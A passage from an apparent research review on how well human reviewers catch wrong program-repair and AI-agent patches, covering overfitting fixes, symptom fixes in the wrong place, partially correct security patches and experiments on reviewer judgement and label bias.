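Cambronero and colleagues also conclude that the students were reluctant to consider large changes. For each bug, they measured the time students spent on one patch that disabled the whole branch, which was about 3% of the time available. In the PHP case, that patch was the correct one. The reluctance may have been mild, however, since dividing the patch-reading time equally among the five patches would have given each about 4%.

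With six people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large benefit. The result also doesn't contradict the clear benefit Tao and colleagues found for high-quality patches. Some of that benefit may have come from learning which line to change, and Cambronero and colleagues gave all their participants that information.

The students had little chance to use knowledge of the project, and they couldn't use debugging tools. The researchers divided the less experienced C programmers equally between the groups but reported no separate results for them, so the experiment doesn't show whether more experienced people choose better.

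### What concrete inputs add

More time and care don't necessarily solve the problem. Martinez and colleagues spent more than ten working days on 84 patches. One researcher compared each patch with the developers' fix, taking from a few minutes to several hours per patch, and then discussed the conclusions with a colleague. When they had doubts, they labelled the patch "unknown". They also rated each patch's readability by its number of variables, logical clauses and method calls. All five of the Nopol patches they judged correct got the rating "easy".

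The generated tests used by Ye and colleagues exposed three of those five as wrong, but only one of the 18 ACS patches that researchers had labelled correct. The inputs that revealed an error could be rare. One of the three Nopol patches failed 21 tests generated by EvoSuite, which produced an average of about 1,700 usable tests per bug.

A short condition is easy to understand, but understanding it only tells a reviewer what the patch does. Checking that the patch handles the reported case adds little, because a test has usually confirmed that already. The reviewer still has to find a case where the patch does something it shouldn't, and the condition may give no hint of one, just as `-1 == stopTime` gives no hint of lap times.

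Comparing how the old tests run before and after a patch may not expose the error either. This method, from the 2018 study by Xiong and colleagues, can expose jKali's chart-drawing patch, but it does not flag Nopol's `if (repeat)` because the tests that passed before the patch still run almost exactly as they did. Finding the error in Nopol's patch requires new inputs.

For a condition on a number, zero and very large values are worth trying as well as values near the threshold, as the `u * v` example shows. For a condition on stored information, such as `stopTime`, a reviewer can search for every method that changes the variable. In the stopwatch, only `split()` stores a time in `stopTime` and leaves the watch running. A reviewer who notices this can expose the error by calling `stop()` after `split()`.

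An input also gives people something definite to discuss. They may disagree about whether `-1 == stopTime` is a reasonable condition, but a maintainer can say whether a watch that ran for 3 seconds should show 1. Somebody still has to know the correct output, because running the shop's patched function on an order of 100 shows only that it charges 100, not that the price should be 90.

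## Fixes in the wrong place

A patch can also be wrong because it changes code that was never at fault, as the checkout correction in the shop example does. Such symptom fixes look especially ordinary when a program crashes, because the crash draws attention to one line and the mistake may be somewhere else.

### How a tool picks the line

Older tools rank statements by a suspiciousness score. One widely used formula is called Ochiai. If *f* failing tests and *p* passing tests run a statement, and *F* tests fail in total, then

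score = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*)).

The score is 1 if every failing test runs the statement and no passing test does. It is 0 if no failing test runs it.

Suppose the shop has two more functions:

```
def find_customer(email):
    return customers.get(email)

def greeting(email):
    customer = find_customer(email)
    return "Dear " + customer.name
```

The shop stores its customers under lower-case email addresses, but `find_customer` looks for the address exactly as the customer typed it. When Ana orders as `Ana@example.com`, the function finds nobody and returns `None`, Python's version of a null value. The program crashes in `greeting` because `None` has no name. The right repair is to convert the address to lower case in `find_customer`.

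One failing test places Ana's order and checks only that a confirmation email goes out. A passing test does the same with a lower-case address, and seven more passing tests look up customers for refunds and order histories.

| Statement | Failing tests | Passing tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup in `find_customer` | 1 | 8 | 1/√9 = 0.33 |
| Last line of `greeting` | 1 | 1 | 1/√2 = 0.71 |

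The faulty line gets the lower score because so many passing tests run it. More failing tests would help. If tests of a refund and an order history also failed for addresses with capitals, the lookup would score 3/√33 = 0.52 and the last line of `greeting` only 1/√6 = 0.41.

A tool can find the right code but try it in the wrong place. *Program Repair: Automated vs. Manual* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a bug in a Java date library, where a multiplication function misses an overflow if the second number is −1. The tool SimFix found no patch for it. SimFix tried one candidate at the faulty line and 81 at a line slightly further down. Thirteen of the 81 contained nearly the same check as the developers' fix, but the function returns before reaching that line when the second number is −1.

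Agents choose a starting point mostly by reading. Shi and colleagues studied 40 runs in which agents had only a bug report or a failing test. In 30 of them the agent began by searching for names in the report or test, and in 7 it went straight to a file because of an explicit clue. For Ana's crash, the error message would include the name `greeting`. An agent that started there could still choose another location, since in 38 of the 40 runs the agent went on to read tests, callers or other code, and in 13 it changed its choice of location.

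Knowing where to make the fix helped GPT-5.6 Luna only slightly. It solved 73.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems from the issue alone and 76.2% when Shi and colleagues also told it which functions or classes the reference patch changes. It solved 77.8% when they told it the cause of the bug but not the location, and 80.0% when they told it both.

### A guard at the crash site

A tool that edits `greeting` can stop Ana's crash with a guard, which is a check that keeps a bad value away from the code that can't handle it:

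```
     customer = find_customer(email)
+    if customer is None:
+        return "Dear customer"
     return "Dear " + customer.name
```

All nine original tests now pass, but Ana gets an email that begins "Dear customer", and the shop still can't find her when she asks for a refund.

Guards are an obvious fix for a tool to try. According to the 2019 study by Wang and colleagues, the template-based tool PAR repaired most of the bugs in its own evaluation with two templates, one of which adds null checks. Guards are also often the right fix. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (2024), Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun gave students nine bugs, two of which came from a missing null check.

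Whether the guard in `greeting` is right depends on why there is no customer:

| Why `find_customer` returns `None` | What should happen | Is the guard right? |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper is a guest without an account | A general greeting | Yes |
| The address contains capitals | The shop should find Ana | No |
| The customer list failed to load | Somebody should get an error message | No |

The diff is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to trace the `None` to its source and decide whether it is a legitimate value there. If it is, `greeting` has to handle it. If it isn't, the guard makes the fault harder to find, because the crash was the only sign of it.

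A doubtful guard may change a program's behavior, even if a reviewer is tempted to accept it as a harmless precaution. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reports that, of the code in agents' patches that the tests didn't need, 89% changed what the program did, for instance by raising or swallowing an error on similar inputs. The other 11% consisted of guards and duplicate checks with no effect.

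### Two hundred lines from the fault

If a patch is in the wrong place, its diff usually doesn't show the faulty code. Liang, Ji and colleagues, in *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid*, give a real case, Math41, from a Java mathematics library. One method calculates the variance (a measure of spread) of part of a list, giving each number a weight. It should add up the weights for that part only, but it adds up the weights for the whole list. The correct patch changes the limits of a loop at line 520. This wrong patch changes line 320, in the method that calls it:

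```
- if (length == 1) {
+ if (length == 5) {
      var = 0.0;
```

The original condition correctly returned zero for a single number, which has no spread. The patch makes the variance of any five numbers zero, and the test that had failed now passes. Another wrong patch returns zero for any odd number of values.

A reader could reject either patch without finding the loop, because the variance of five different numbers shouldn't be zero. The guard in `greeting` has no such obvious sign of error. Its diff is readable and accounts for the crash, and `find_customer` may well be in a different file.

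### Correct patches in unexpected places

A fault can have more than one correct repair, so a reviewer can't reject a patch just because it edits an unexpected place. Of the 177 tool patches that Wang and colleagues considered correct in 2019, 12 edited a different place from the developers' fix. Nine of these were in the same method and the other three in the same class. The furthest, 430 lines away, was a SimFix patch for the copied data series in the charting library, the bug that tool authors had disagreed about.

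One bug in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues made a Java method return null for text beginning with two minus signs when it should have raised an error. The developers removed the check that returned null from one method and put a stricter check in another. One student left the check where it was and replaced `return null` with an error. Zhang and colleagues count this repair as correct because one of the two methods is called only from the other. If an outside program called the inner method directly, the two patches could behave differently, and a reviewer wouldn't learn this from the diff.

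Agents usually change the same file as the developers but often not the same function. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) puts the figures for successful patches at over 90% for the file and about 27% for the function. Shi and colleagues compared an agent's successful patches with each other, for bugs that the same model had solved at least twice with different guidance:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
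|---|---|---|
| Bugs solved at least twice (counted per model) | 1,095 | 1,851 |
| Patches changed different files | 11.6% | 9.9% |
| Patches changed different lines | 39.3% | 44.7% |

"Successful" here means that the patches passed the benchmark's tests. Audits with stronger tests, such as the one by Wang and colleagues in 2025, have found wrong patches among those that passed. Neither of these location studies reports whether patches in unusual places were wrong more often.

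Patches that edit another file instead of the reference file are more likely to fail. On SWE-bench Verified, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* reports two figures for the share of failed patches that changed the reference file, 62.7% and 59.3%. If an agent solves half of its problems, these figures imply that at most about a fifth of the patches that don't change the reference file pass the tests, compared with about three fifths of those that change it. An agent that solves more problems would probably do better in both groups.

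Shi and colleagues found a more favourable result in a small sample. They read 40 runs in which they had given the agent only wrong locations. In 23 runs, the agent made its main edit in the suggested code, and 9 of those patches passed. In the other 17, it made its main edit elsewhere, and 13 passed.

Several recent studies have sorted agents' failures by location:

- In *BC-Bench* (2026), which uses bugs in business software, GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 failed 176 times. In 29.5% of these failures it edited none of the reference files, and in another 18% it edited the right file in the wrong region.
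- *AgentForge* (2026) attributes 12 of 30 failures to the wrong file or line.
- *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports that a security agent failed to find or examine the place of the developers' fix in 9 of 24 bugs.
- *Coherence Collapse* (2026) separates agents that never find the relevant code from those that read it and then edit something else. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the second kind made up 27.3% of failures in one set of runs.

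These numbers are evidence that agents often edit the wrong place, but they are weak evidence of what reviewers miss. Most of these patches failed their tests, so a project that runs its tests would have stopped them before review.

### Students with wrong patches

The two most detailed recent experiments on people and wrong patches both used students. Eladawy and colleagues recruited 40 graduate students and senior undergraduates, with a median of 6 years of programming experience but less than 2 years of Java. Each had about 30 minutes for each of four Java bugs. They got no suggestion for one bug, and for the others they got the developers' fix, a correct patch from a repair tool, or a tool's overfitting patch. Nobody told them which kind of patch they had, but they knew that a patch could pass the tests without fixing the bug.

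| Suggestion | Correct | Overfitting | Failed a test | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Overfitting tool patch | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct tool patch | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Developers' fix | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(The last two rows add up to more than 40 because for one bug the tool's patch and the developers' fix were identical, and those sessions count in both.)

Of the 40 students who received an overfitting patch, 27 handed one in, compared with 6 of the 40 who received no suggestion. The drop in correct patches, from 15 to 8, is less certain (p = 0.08). Many students with no suggestion handed in nothing, so the wrong suggestions led many students who would otherwise have handed in nothing to hand in wrong patches.

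The students rated the overfitting patches 6.05 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.75 for the correct tool patches, and one complained of "treating symptoms rather than disease". But they often submitted the overfitting patches despite their doubts. After 30 of the 40 sessions with an overfitting patch, the student's explanation showed no real understanding of the bug, and in 23 of those 30 the student had submitted the suggestion. Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced students did better, although students are a poor group for studying the effects of long experience.

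Zhang and colleagues asked their participants directly whether a patch was correct, which gives something closer to a miss rate. They gave eight Java bugs to 20 people from graduate software engineering classes, some of whom had worked as professional developers. The participants worked in five groups of four and had four hours for all eight bugs. Three groups received reports from the tools PraPR, SimFix and ACS, one received a list of suspicious lines ranked by Ochiai, and one worked unaided.

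Participants recognised 21 of 23 correct patches (91%) but only 5 of 21 wrong ones (24%). They spent an average of 10.3 minutes on each wrong patch and 7.3 on each correct one, so carelessness doesn't explain the misses. The wrong patches also affected participants' own fixes. Only 23% of the patches they submitted after seeing a wrong one were correct, compared with 70% in the group that had only the list of lines.

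The 76% figure is rough because the 21 judgements came from at most 12 people, and participants had to translate PraPR's compiled patches back into readable code. It is still far above the 3% to 5% for the professionals in the study by Le and colleagues. Those professionals could see the reference patch, which seems the most likely reason for much of the gap, though the people and the patches also differed.

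Neither research team reported how many of the wrong patches edited the wrong place. This error probably had few opportunities to mislead anyone in the experiment by Eladawy and colleagues, because they left out bugs that needed changes in several locations and the failing tests quickly led students to the right method.

### Wrong patches that point to the fault

Liang and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of location. They gave four Java bugs to 30 students with at least three years of programming experience, who had 30 minutes per bug. Ten students tried each bug without patches, ten with a set of patches from 13 repair tools, and ten with the same patches and a filter called InPaFer. The table gives the number out of ten who fixed the bug:

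| Bug | Patches (correct) | What the wrong patches were like | No patches | Patches | Patches and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart9 | 26 (4) | Nearly all changed the faulty code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Math41 | 48 (1) | Changed various wrong places | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Lang14 | 8 (0) | Contained part of the right code | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Lang22 | 24 (0) | Contained meaningless code | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Wrong patches hurt participants on Lang22, where everyone succeeded without them but half failed with them. On Lang14 the patches seem to have helped, even though none was correct. One participant said they showed which method to call. Patches helped most on Chart9, where students said the patches had led them to the faulty code. Four of those patches were correct, so their location can't explain all of the benefit.

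A second experiment supports the idea that location was a large part of it. Twenty other people, eight of them company developers, tried the same bugs with either the filter or a ranked list of suspicious lines. The list ranked the faulty line for Chart9 13th, and only 2 of 10 people fixed the bug with it, compared with 9 of 10 who used the patches and filter. Eleven of the 20 said they would give up on such a list if the first three lines were wrong. Wrong patches can apparently point people to the faulty code better than a bad ranking does when nearly all of the patches change the same code.

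Math41 is the only bug in these three studies whose wrong patches the researchers describe as being in the wrong place. The drop from 8 to 6 is only two people and could easily be chance. The number of patches may also have caused it, since Liang, Lou and colleagues (2020) report in an earlier version of the paper that nearly everyone in this group complained about having too many to read. As in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, those who failed had not necessarily accepted a wrong patch. No study here measures how often reviewers approve a single patch that fixes a symptom in one place and leaves the cause in another.

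With the InPaFer filter, all ten students fixed Math41. InPaFer groups the patches and has the user answer yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a method should change, whether a line should run in the failing test, or whether a variable should have a certain value. Each answer removes the patches that conflict with it. When Liang and colleagues simulated a user who always answered correctly, the filter removed every wrong patch for 42 of 88 bugs. They examined five of the bugs where wrong patches remained, and for each bug the remaining patches all behaved alike in the failing test. One pair changed the same condition in different ways. Such questions are therefore better at exposing an edit in the wrong place than a wrong condition in the right place.

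Participants most often chose the question about which method should change, because they found it the easiest to answer. In the shop example, the question would be whether `greeting` or `find_customer` should change. Someone who knows that Ana has an account can answer it without reading the patch.

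## Security fixes that are incomplete or break other behaviour

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. A patch must close the vulnerability and preserve the program's legitimate behaviour. A patch that does only the first is a *partially correct security patch*. A patch is wrong if it leaves the vulnerability open, even if it blocks the reported attack.

JavaMelody, a monitoring tool for Java web applications, printed a network address on a web page with the line `write(remoteAddr)`. An attacker could supply a piece of code in place of the address, and the browser of anyone who opened the page would run it. Security specialists call this cross-site scripting. Here are three ways to repair the line:

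| Repair | Does it stop the attack? | Does the page still show the address? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the text `<script>` from the address | Only if the attacker uses that tag | Yes |
| Delete the line | Yes | No |
| Encode the address, so that the browser displays it as plain text | Yes | Yes |

The first repair is invented for comparison. Several repair tools produced something like the second, and the developers chose the third.

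Tests can miss both kinds of failure. A *proof-of-vulnerability test* carries out a known attack and fails if the attack works, but it doesn't try every variation of that attack. The other tests check normal use, and none of JavaMelody's tests checked that the page showed the address. The diff can also mislead a reviewer, because the deletion removes the dangerous line, which looks like what the reviewer wanted.

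### How often each failure occurs

Bui, Paramitha and colleagues (2023), in *APR4Vul*, ran ten repair tools on 79 vulnerabilities in real Java projects and told the tools which lines were faulty. The tools found patches that passed all the tests for only 16 of the vulnerabilities. Three of the researchers then compared each of these patches with the developers' fix. Their table covers 69 patches:

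| Result | Patches |
|---|---|
| Closes the vulnerability and preserves other behaviour | 30 (43%) |
| Closes the vulnerability but breaks something | 20 (29%) |
| Leaves the vulnerability open | 19 (28%) |

The two failures were about equally common. The labels were not always obvious, since the researchers agreed on only about 75% of them before discussing the rest.

Studies of AI-written fixes disagree about whether it is more common for a fix to be incomplete or to break other behaviour. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports that 79 of about 320 patches (24.8%) were fully correct. Another 51.4% failed both the security test and at least some functional tests, and 10.3% worked normally but remained open to attack. The average scores imply that only one other patch stopped the attack. In the study by Le, Shi and Xing mentioned earlier, by contrast, a third of the patches that stopped a crash failed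 the developers' tests.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) looks at programs that pass an AI model's output to something that can act on it, such as a database or a web page. On average, 72.3% of the patches generated by AI agents passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. One of the programs, ChuanhuChatGPT, displayed web code from a model without cleaning it. The agents' patches for such programs tended to filter only certain keywords or one message route, so an attack could still get through elsewhere.

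*PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes an example of an incomplete fix and one of a fix that broke other behaviour. In the first program, the developers' fix added checks on a file setting to both the general configuration and the configuration for OpsGenie, an alerting service. Every model and agent left out the general check. The second program cached the results of password checks, and an attacker could use a crafted username and password to get in without valid credentials. An AI patch stopped the attack by removing the password from the key that identifies each cached result. But results for different passwords could then get mixed up, and ordinary logins stopped working properly.

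People also write incomplete security fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists three in widely used Python projects (PyYAML, Pillow and Django), and each led to a new vulnerability report. The PyYAML fix later let attackers run their own code.

### Students judge 34 security patches

*On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment on how people judge such patches. The participants were 72 master's students in computer science. Most had used Java in university projects, but 58% had no experience of finding vulnerabilities. The students received about 90 minutes of training in recognising vulnerabilities and, a week later, an introduction to repair tools.

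In a three-hour session, the students judged 34 patches for seven of the vulnerabilities that Bui and colleagues had used. For each vulnerability, the code editor highlighted the faulty line and showed four or five patches from different tools. The students were told that all the patches passed the tests, but they didn't have the reference patches. They had to rate each patch as wrong, partially correct or correct, and then adopt one per vulnerability.

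Papotti and colleagues report that students identified 43.33% of the wrong patches and 24.32% of the correct ones. The paper also prints the number of students who gave each answer for each patch, and these counts add up differently:

| Expert label | Patches | Called wrong | Called partially correct | Called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 17 | 828 (67%) | 286 (23%) | 127 (10%) |
| Partially correct | 10 | 547 (75%) | 134 (18%) | 49 (7%) |
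| Correct | 7 | 284 (56%) | 114 (22%) | 113 (22%) |

(The counts include 73 answers per patch, one more than the reported number of participants.)

Students accepted 10% of the wrong patches and 7% of the partially correct ones as correct. These miss rates are low, but the students also called more than half of the correct patches wrong. They answered "wrong" 67% of the time across all 34 patches, so they were no more likely to reject a wrong patch than the average patch in the experiment.

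Only 7 of the 34 patches (21%) were correct. The students were about twice as likely to call a patch correct when it was correct as when it was faulty, but 176 of their 289 "correct" verdicts (61%) were still for faulty patches.

Papotti and colleagues conclude that code review effectively filters out wrong and partially correct patches, but the review in their study would also have filtered out most of the correct ones. The students in the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues made the opposite mistake, accepting 76% of the wrong patches and rejecting only 9% of the correct ones. Neither group had the reference patch, so a low miss rate among students may reflect their readiness to reject patches more than their ability to find errors.

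The pilot study by Papotti and colleagues supports this interpretation. It used the same patches, except for those from a tool called SeqTrans, and 16 students gave usable answers. The next table leaves out SeqTrans from the main experiment too, and gives the share of answers that called a patch correct:

| Expert label | Pilot | Main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22% | 8% |
| Partially correct | 26% | 7% |
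| Correct | 44% | 19% |

The pilot students accepted more patches of every kind than the main group did, and it isn't clear why. In both experiments, the acceptance rate for correct patches was roughly twice the rate for wrong ones. The pilot had only 16 people, so its figures are imprecise, but the miss rate for partially correct patches evidently varies a great deal even among similar students.

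Students' answers of "partially correct" also seem to have had little to do with whether a patch was partially correct. In the main experiment, they gave this answer for 23% of wrong patches, 18% of partially correct ones and 22% of correct ones. They may have used it when they were unsure.

### Four patches for one line

One of the seven vulnerabilities was in JavaMelody, and it had four patches. According to one participant, two of the patches delete the unsafe code and two encode it. The deletions appear to be those from ARJA and RSRepair. SeqTrans produced the same fix as the developers. TBar, a tool that uses repair templates, replaced the line with `javascriptEncode(remoteAddr);`, which calls an encoding function but no longer calls `write`.

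| Patch | Expert label | Called wrong | Called partially correct | Called correct | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARJA (deletes) | Partially correct | 57 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| RSRepair (deletes) | Partially correct | 59 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| TBar (encodes, doesn't write) | Partially correct | 36 | 25 | 12 | 20 |
| SeqTrans (encodes and writes) | Correct | 17 | 27 | 29 | 45 |

Students called TBar's patch correct 16% of the time, compared with 6% for the two deletions, although the expert label is the same for all three. More students probably accepted TBar's patch because of the word "encode", since encoding is the standard defence against this attack. A reader who recognises the right technique may not check that the result still reaches the page.

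The comparison covers only one vulnerability, but it is useful because everyone judged all the patches for the same line. It also fits the earlier evidence that people distrust an obvious deletion more than a removal that looks like a repair.

Distrust of deletions can lead people to reject good patches. Three of the tools' patches for an infinite loop in Commons Compress, a Java library for compressed files, remove code. Papotti and colleagues label all three correct, but students called them wrong in 56% of their answers. One student objected that the patches "just remove parts of the code", while another wrote that they had found useless code.

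Even the experts' labels for this vulnerability are open to question. Bui and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the experiment, describe the tools' patches for it as incorrect in their introduction. But the main result doesn't depend on these labels, because even without the three disputed patches, students called 55% of the correct ones wrong.

### Comparing the tools

Miss rates also varied by tool. Students called jKali's wrong patches correct in 5 of 146 answers (3%) and SeqTrans's in 60 of 438 (14%). jKali can only remove or bypass code, while SeqTrans is a neural network that learns from human security fixes. Students may notice removals more readily than errors in patches that resemble human work, but these figures alone don't establish that.

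Part of the difference could come from the vulnerabilities, because the tools didn't produce wrong patches for the same ones. Two vulnerabilities, in the Spring web framework and in Jenkins, a program that automates builds, had wrong patches from both tools. Restricting the comparison to these two gives an even larger gap:

| Tool | Spring: called correct | Jenkins: called correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
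| jKali | 0 of 73 | 5 of 73 | 3% |
| jGenProg | 10 of 73 | 4 of 73 | 10% |
| TBar | 15 of 73 | 9 of 73 | 16% |
| SeqTrans | 11 of 73 | 14 of 73 | 17% |

The tool that generated a patch only roughly indicates the type of error. ARJA, RSRepair and jGenProg can also delete code, and a SeqTrans patch can fail in many ways. jKali's figure comes from just two patches.

The six wrong SeqTrans patches in the experiment appear to have failed the tests, although Papotti and colleagues write that they ran the tests on SeqTrans's patches themselves and that every patch in the experiment had passed. Bui and colleagues found that only two of the ten SeqTrans patches that compiled also passed the tests, and both were identical to the developers' fixes, which were in the tool's training data. Their table shows no passing SeqTrans patch for any of the kinds of vulnerability that the six wrong patches were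 meant to fix. If the six did fail, a project that ran its tests would have stopped them before review.

The confusion may come from a summary by Bui and colleagues. They write that of ten patches that pass the tests, a developer could expect four to be usable, three to close the vulnerability but need more work, and three to be useless. The summary describes all the tools together, but Papotti and colleagues quote it as the result for SeqTrans alone.

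Students' answers about the other tools are unaffected by this problem. Without SeqTrans, they called 8% of the wrong patches correct instead of 10%.

### Adopting a patch is different from approving it

Students had to adopt one patch for each vulnerability, even if they thought all of them were wrong. For Spring and Jenkins, every available patch was wrong. For an infinite loop in the image library Commons Imaging, students chose between four partially correct patches and one wrong one, and 45 of 73 adopted the wrong one. Only 14 had called that patch correct, so at least 31 adopted it with reservations or as the least bad option.

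Across all seven vulnerabilities, students adopted patches 511 times but judged them "correct" only 289 times. In at least 222 adoptions (43%), therefore, the student had not judged the patch correct, so the adoption figures are a poor measure of how often students missed errors.

They do show how well students chose when a correct patch was available. That was the case for four vulnerabilities:

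| Project | Correct patches on offer | Students who adopted one (of 73) | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaMelody | 1 of 4 | 45 | 18 |
| Cloud Foundry UAA | 2 of 5 | 30 | 29 |
| Commons Compress | 3 of 5 | 43 | 44 |
| XStream | 1 of 5 | 31 | 15 |

Students chose much better than chance for JavaMelody and XStream but no better than chance for the other two. In total, the patch was correct in 149 of 292 adoptions (51%), compared with 36% for random choice. Patch order may also have influenced these choices, because Papotti and colleagues found signs that students favoured patches near the top of the list.

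Adopting a partially correct patch can be reasonable. Bui and colleagues point out that restoring a lost function is generally easier than devising a security fix. If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, maintainers may prefer a page without addresses to one that runs the attackers' code. But a reviewer can make that decision only after noticing what the patch removes.

### Choosing between two AI patches

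Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked what makes people prefer one security patch to another. They got valid answers from 79 master's students and 14 professionals at three companies in Hungary, Italy and France. Ten of the professionals reported the highest level of experience in both Java and security.

Each participant saw four Java vulnerabilities, each with one patch from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They knew that both patches passed the relevant tests but not that AI models had written them. They rated each patch on six statements, chose the better patch and explained their choice. The researchers had checked by hand that all eight patches fixed the vulnerability without changing other behaviour. The experiment therefore can't measure how often reviewers miss faulty patches, but it indicates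 what people look for in a security patch.

Four of the six ratings predicted the choice. The table gives the factor by which the odds of choosing a patch rose for each extra point, on a five-point scale, that it had over the other patch:

| Statement about the patch | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| It preserves the existing functionality | × 2.6 |
| I understand how it removes the vulnerability | × 2.5 |
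| It removes the vulnerability | × 2.1 |
| It can be applied without further changes | × 1.9 |

Participants apparently cared about both requirements of a security patch. But the ratings reflect what they believed the patches did, which may not be what the patches actually did. Some participants may also have picked a favourite patch first and then rated it higher on everything. Among the professionals alone, no rating was a statistically significant predictor of their choices, which is unsurprising because there were only 56.

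The written explanations give a somewhat different picture. Iannone and colleagues sorted the reasons in all 372 explanations into themes, and an explanation could belong to more than one:

| Theme | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 49% | 27% |
| Code that is easy to understand | 34% | 43% |
| Robustness and functional behaviour | 32% | 25% |
| Maintainability | 19% | 25% |

Only 25 explanations (7%) mentioned that the patch preserved the program's functionality, although the rating for preserved functionality had the strongest link with the choice. Most of the other reasons under "robustness" concerned error handling or covering more cases. People may check for lost functionality without writing about it, or assume that a patch preserves functionality unless they see a reason to doubt it.

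The professionals mentioned security significantly less often than the students did, and mentioned good coding practices more often (14% against 3%). Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals assumed the patches were correct because they had passed the tests. This assumption did no harm here, but it would be a mistake with the JavaMelody patches, which also passed but were only partially correct. The sample was too small to show whether professionals generally make this assumption.

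In the experiment, 86% of participants said readability influenced their choices, and 82% said comments in the code did. But a readable, well-commented patch can still be wrong. An AI model can write a clear comment about how its patch blocks an attack even if the patch leaves another way in. None of the eight patches was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether good comments would lead people to accept an incorrect patch.

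Participants gave security as a reason in nearly half of their explanations, even though the researchers considered both patches secure. One participant wrote that an attacker could "probably" bypass the other patch's filter. Either participants saw weaknesses that weren't there, or they noticed real differences that the researchers thought unimportant.

### What people do when they learn where a patch came from

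Both experiments had a second stage, in which participants were told something about the origin of the patches and could change their choice. Papotti and colleagues told one group, truthfully, that SeqTrans was a security tool, and told the other group, falsely, that one of the general-purpose tools was a security tool.

In both groups, more students adopted patches from the supposed security tool after hearing this. Many of the changes were useless or harmful. Students in the group that heard the truth switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. Papotti and colleagues attribute the switches to authority bias, a tendency to trust whoever appears to be an expert.

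Six of the seven SeqTrans patches were wrong, so anyone who switched to that tool was likely to choose a wrong one. With a better tool, following the label might have improved the choices. The experiment had no group that reconsidered its choices without new information, so some students might have switched anyway. It also did not establish whether a false label is as persuasive as a true one.

Iannone and colleagues tested a different label. After each choice, they told participants that a human had written one of the two patches and an AI model the other. The patch attributed to the human was the one the participant had chosen in half of the rounds and the one they had rejected in the rest.

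| Supposed author of the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 of 158 (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| AI model | 30 of 158 (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |

Students were three times as likely to abandon their choice if they thought an AI model had written it. The professionals showed no such difference, but they abandoned their choice only twice in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed one.

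Most participants didn't mention the supposed author when they explained their final choice. In 36 of the 101 explanations that did, participants said it made no difference, and none of them had switched. Others said they preferred the human patch, often because they thought a human would know the system better. One student wrote that, as a non-expert, they were inclined to "let the human expert patch through".

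Studies of trust in automated repair have had mixed results. Papotti and colleagues cite a study in which 51 programmers with at least three years' experience trusted repairs more if they thought a human had made them. In another study they cite, inexperienced developers trusted automated repairs more than human ones. In both of the new experiments, a label could change students' choices, towards a specialised tool in one and away from AI in the other.

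All the patches in the experiment by Iannone and colleagues were correct, so switching could not lead students to choose a wrong one. The same preference for the human label would have produced misses if the patch carrying it had been wrong, and prevented some if the patch labelled as AI had been wrong. A reviewer who knows how often a particular tool's patches are wrong has a reason to read them more or less carefully. The students had only the label, which was sometimes false in both experiments.

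## What experienced reviewers and maintainers still miss

Students did most of the reviewing in the experiments on misplaced fixes and security patches, so experienced reviewers might miss fewer errors. Some researchers measure experience in years of work, others ask about specialist knowledge such as security, and others mean familiarity with a particular program.

In the shop example, a developer with years of code review experience may try an order of exactly 100 out of habit and so expose the shifted boundary. That habit wouldn't help with the checkout correction, but a colleague who joined last month and works on phone orders might object to it immediately. If a patch to the shop's login page left a security hole open, both could miss it unless they knew how attackers get in.

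### Years of work and a request to look

The experiments on repair patches provide little evidence about whether years of experience help people judge patches. Several published no comparison of participants by experience, and in the study by Tao and colleagues, experienced participants had an advantage in writing fixes but not in judging them.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) directly measured how well reviewers detect faults, although in new code written by people, not in repairs. The researchers recruited 150 participants online, of whom 71% had at least three years of professional experience and 65% reviewed code daily. Each reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which register new users of a web service. The researchers had written the code for the experiment, so no participant already knew it. They asked participants to assume that it compiled and passed all its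 tests.

The code contained two vulnerabilities. It protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. And if a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. Braz and colleagues assigned participants at random to one of four sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
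|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference. The checklists had no statistically significant further effect, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to this code.

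Reviewers who got the request were about three times as likely to find at least one vulnerability (84 of 117, or 72%) as those who didn't (8 of 33, or 24%). Braz and colleagues write that they were eight times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds of 84:33 with odds of 8:25.

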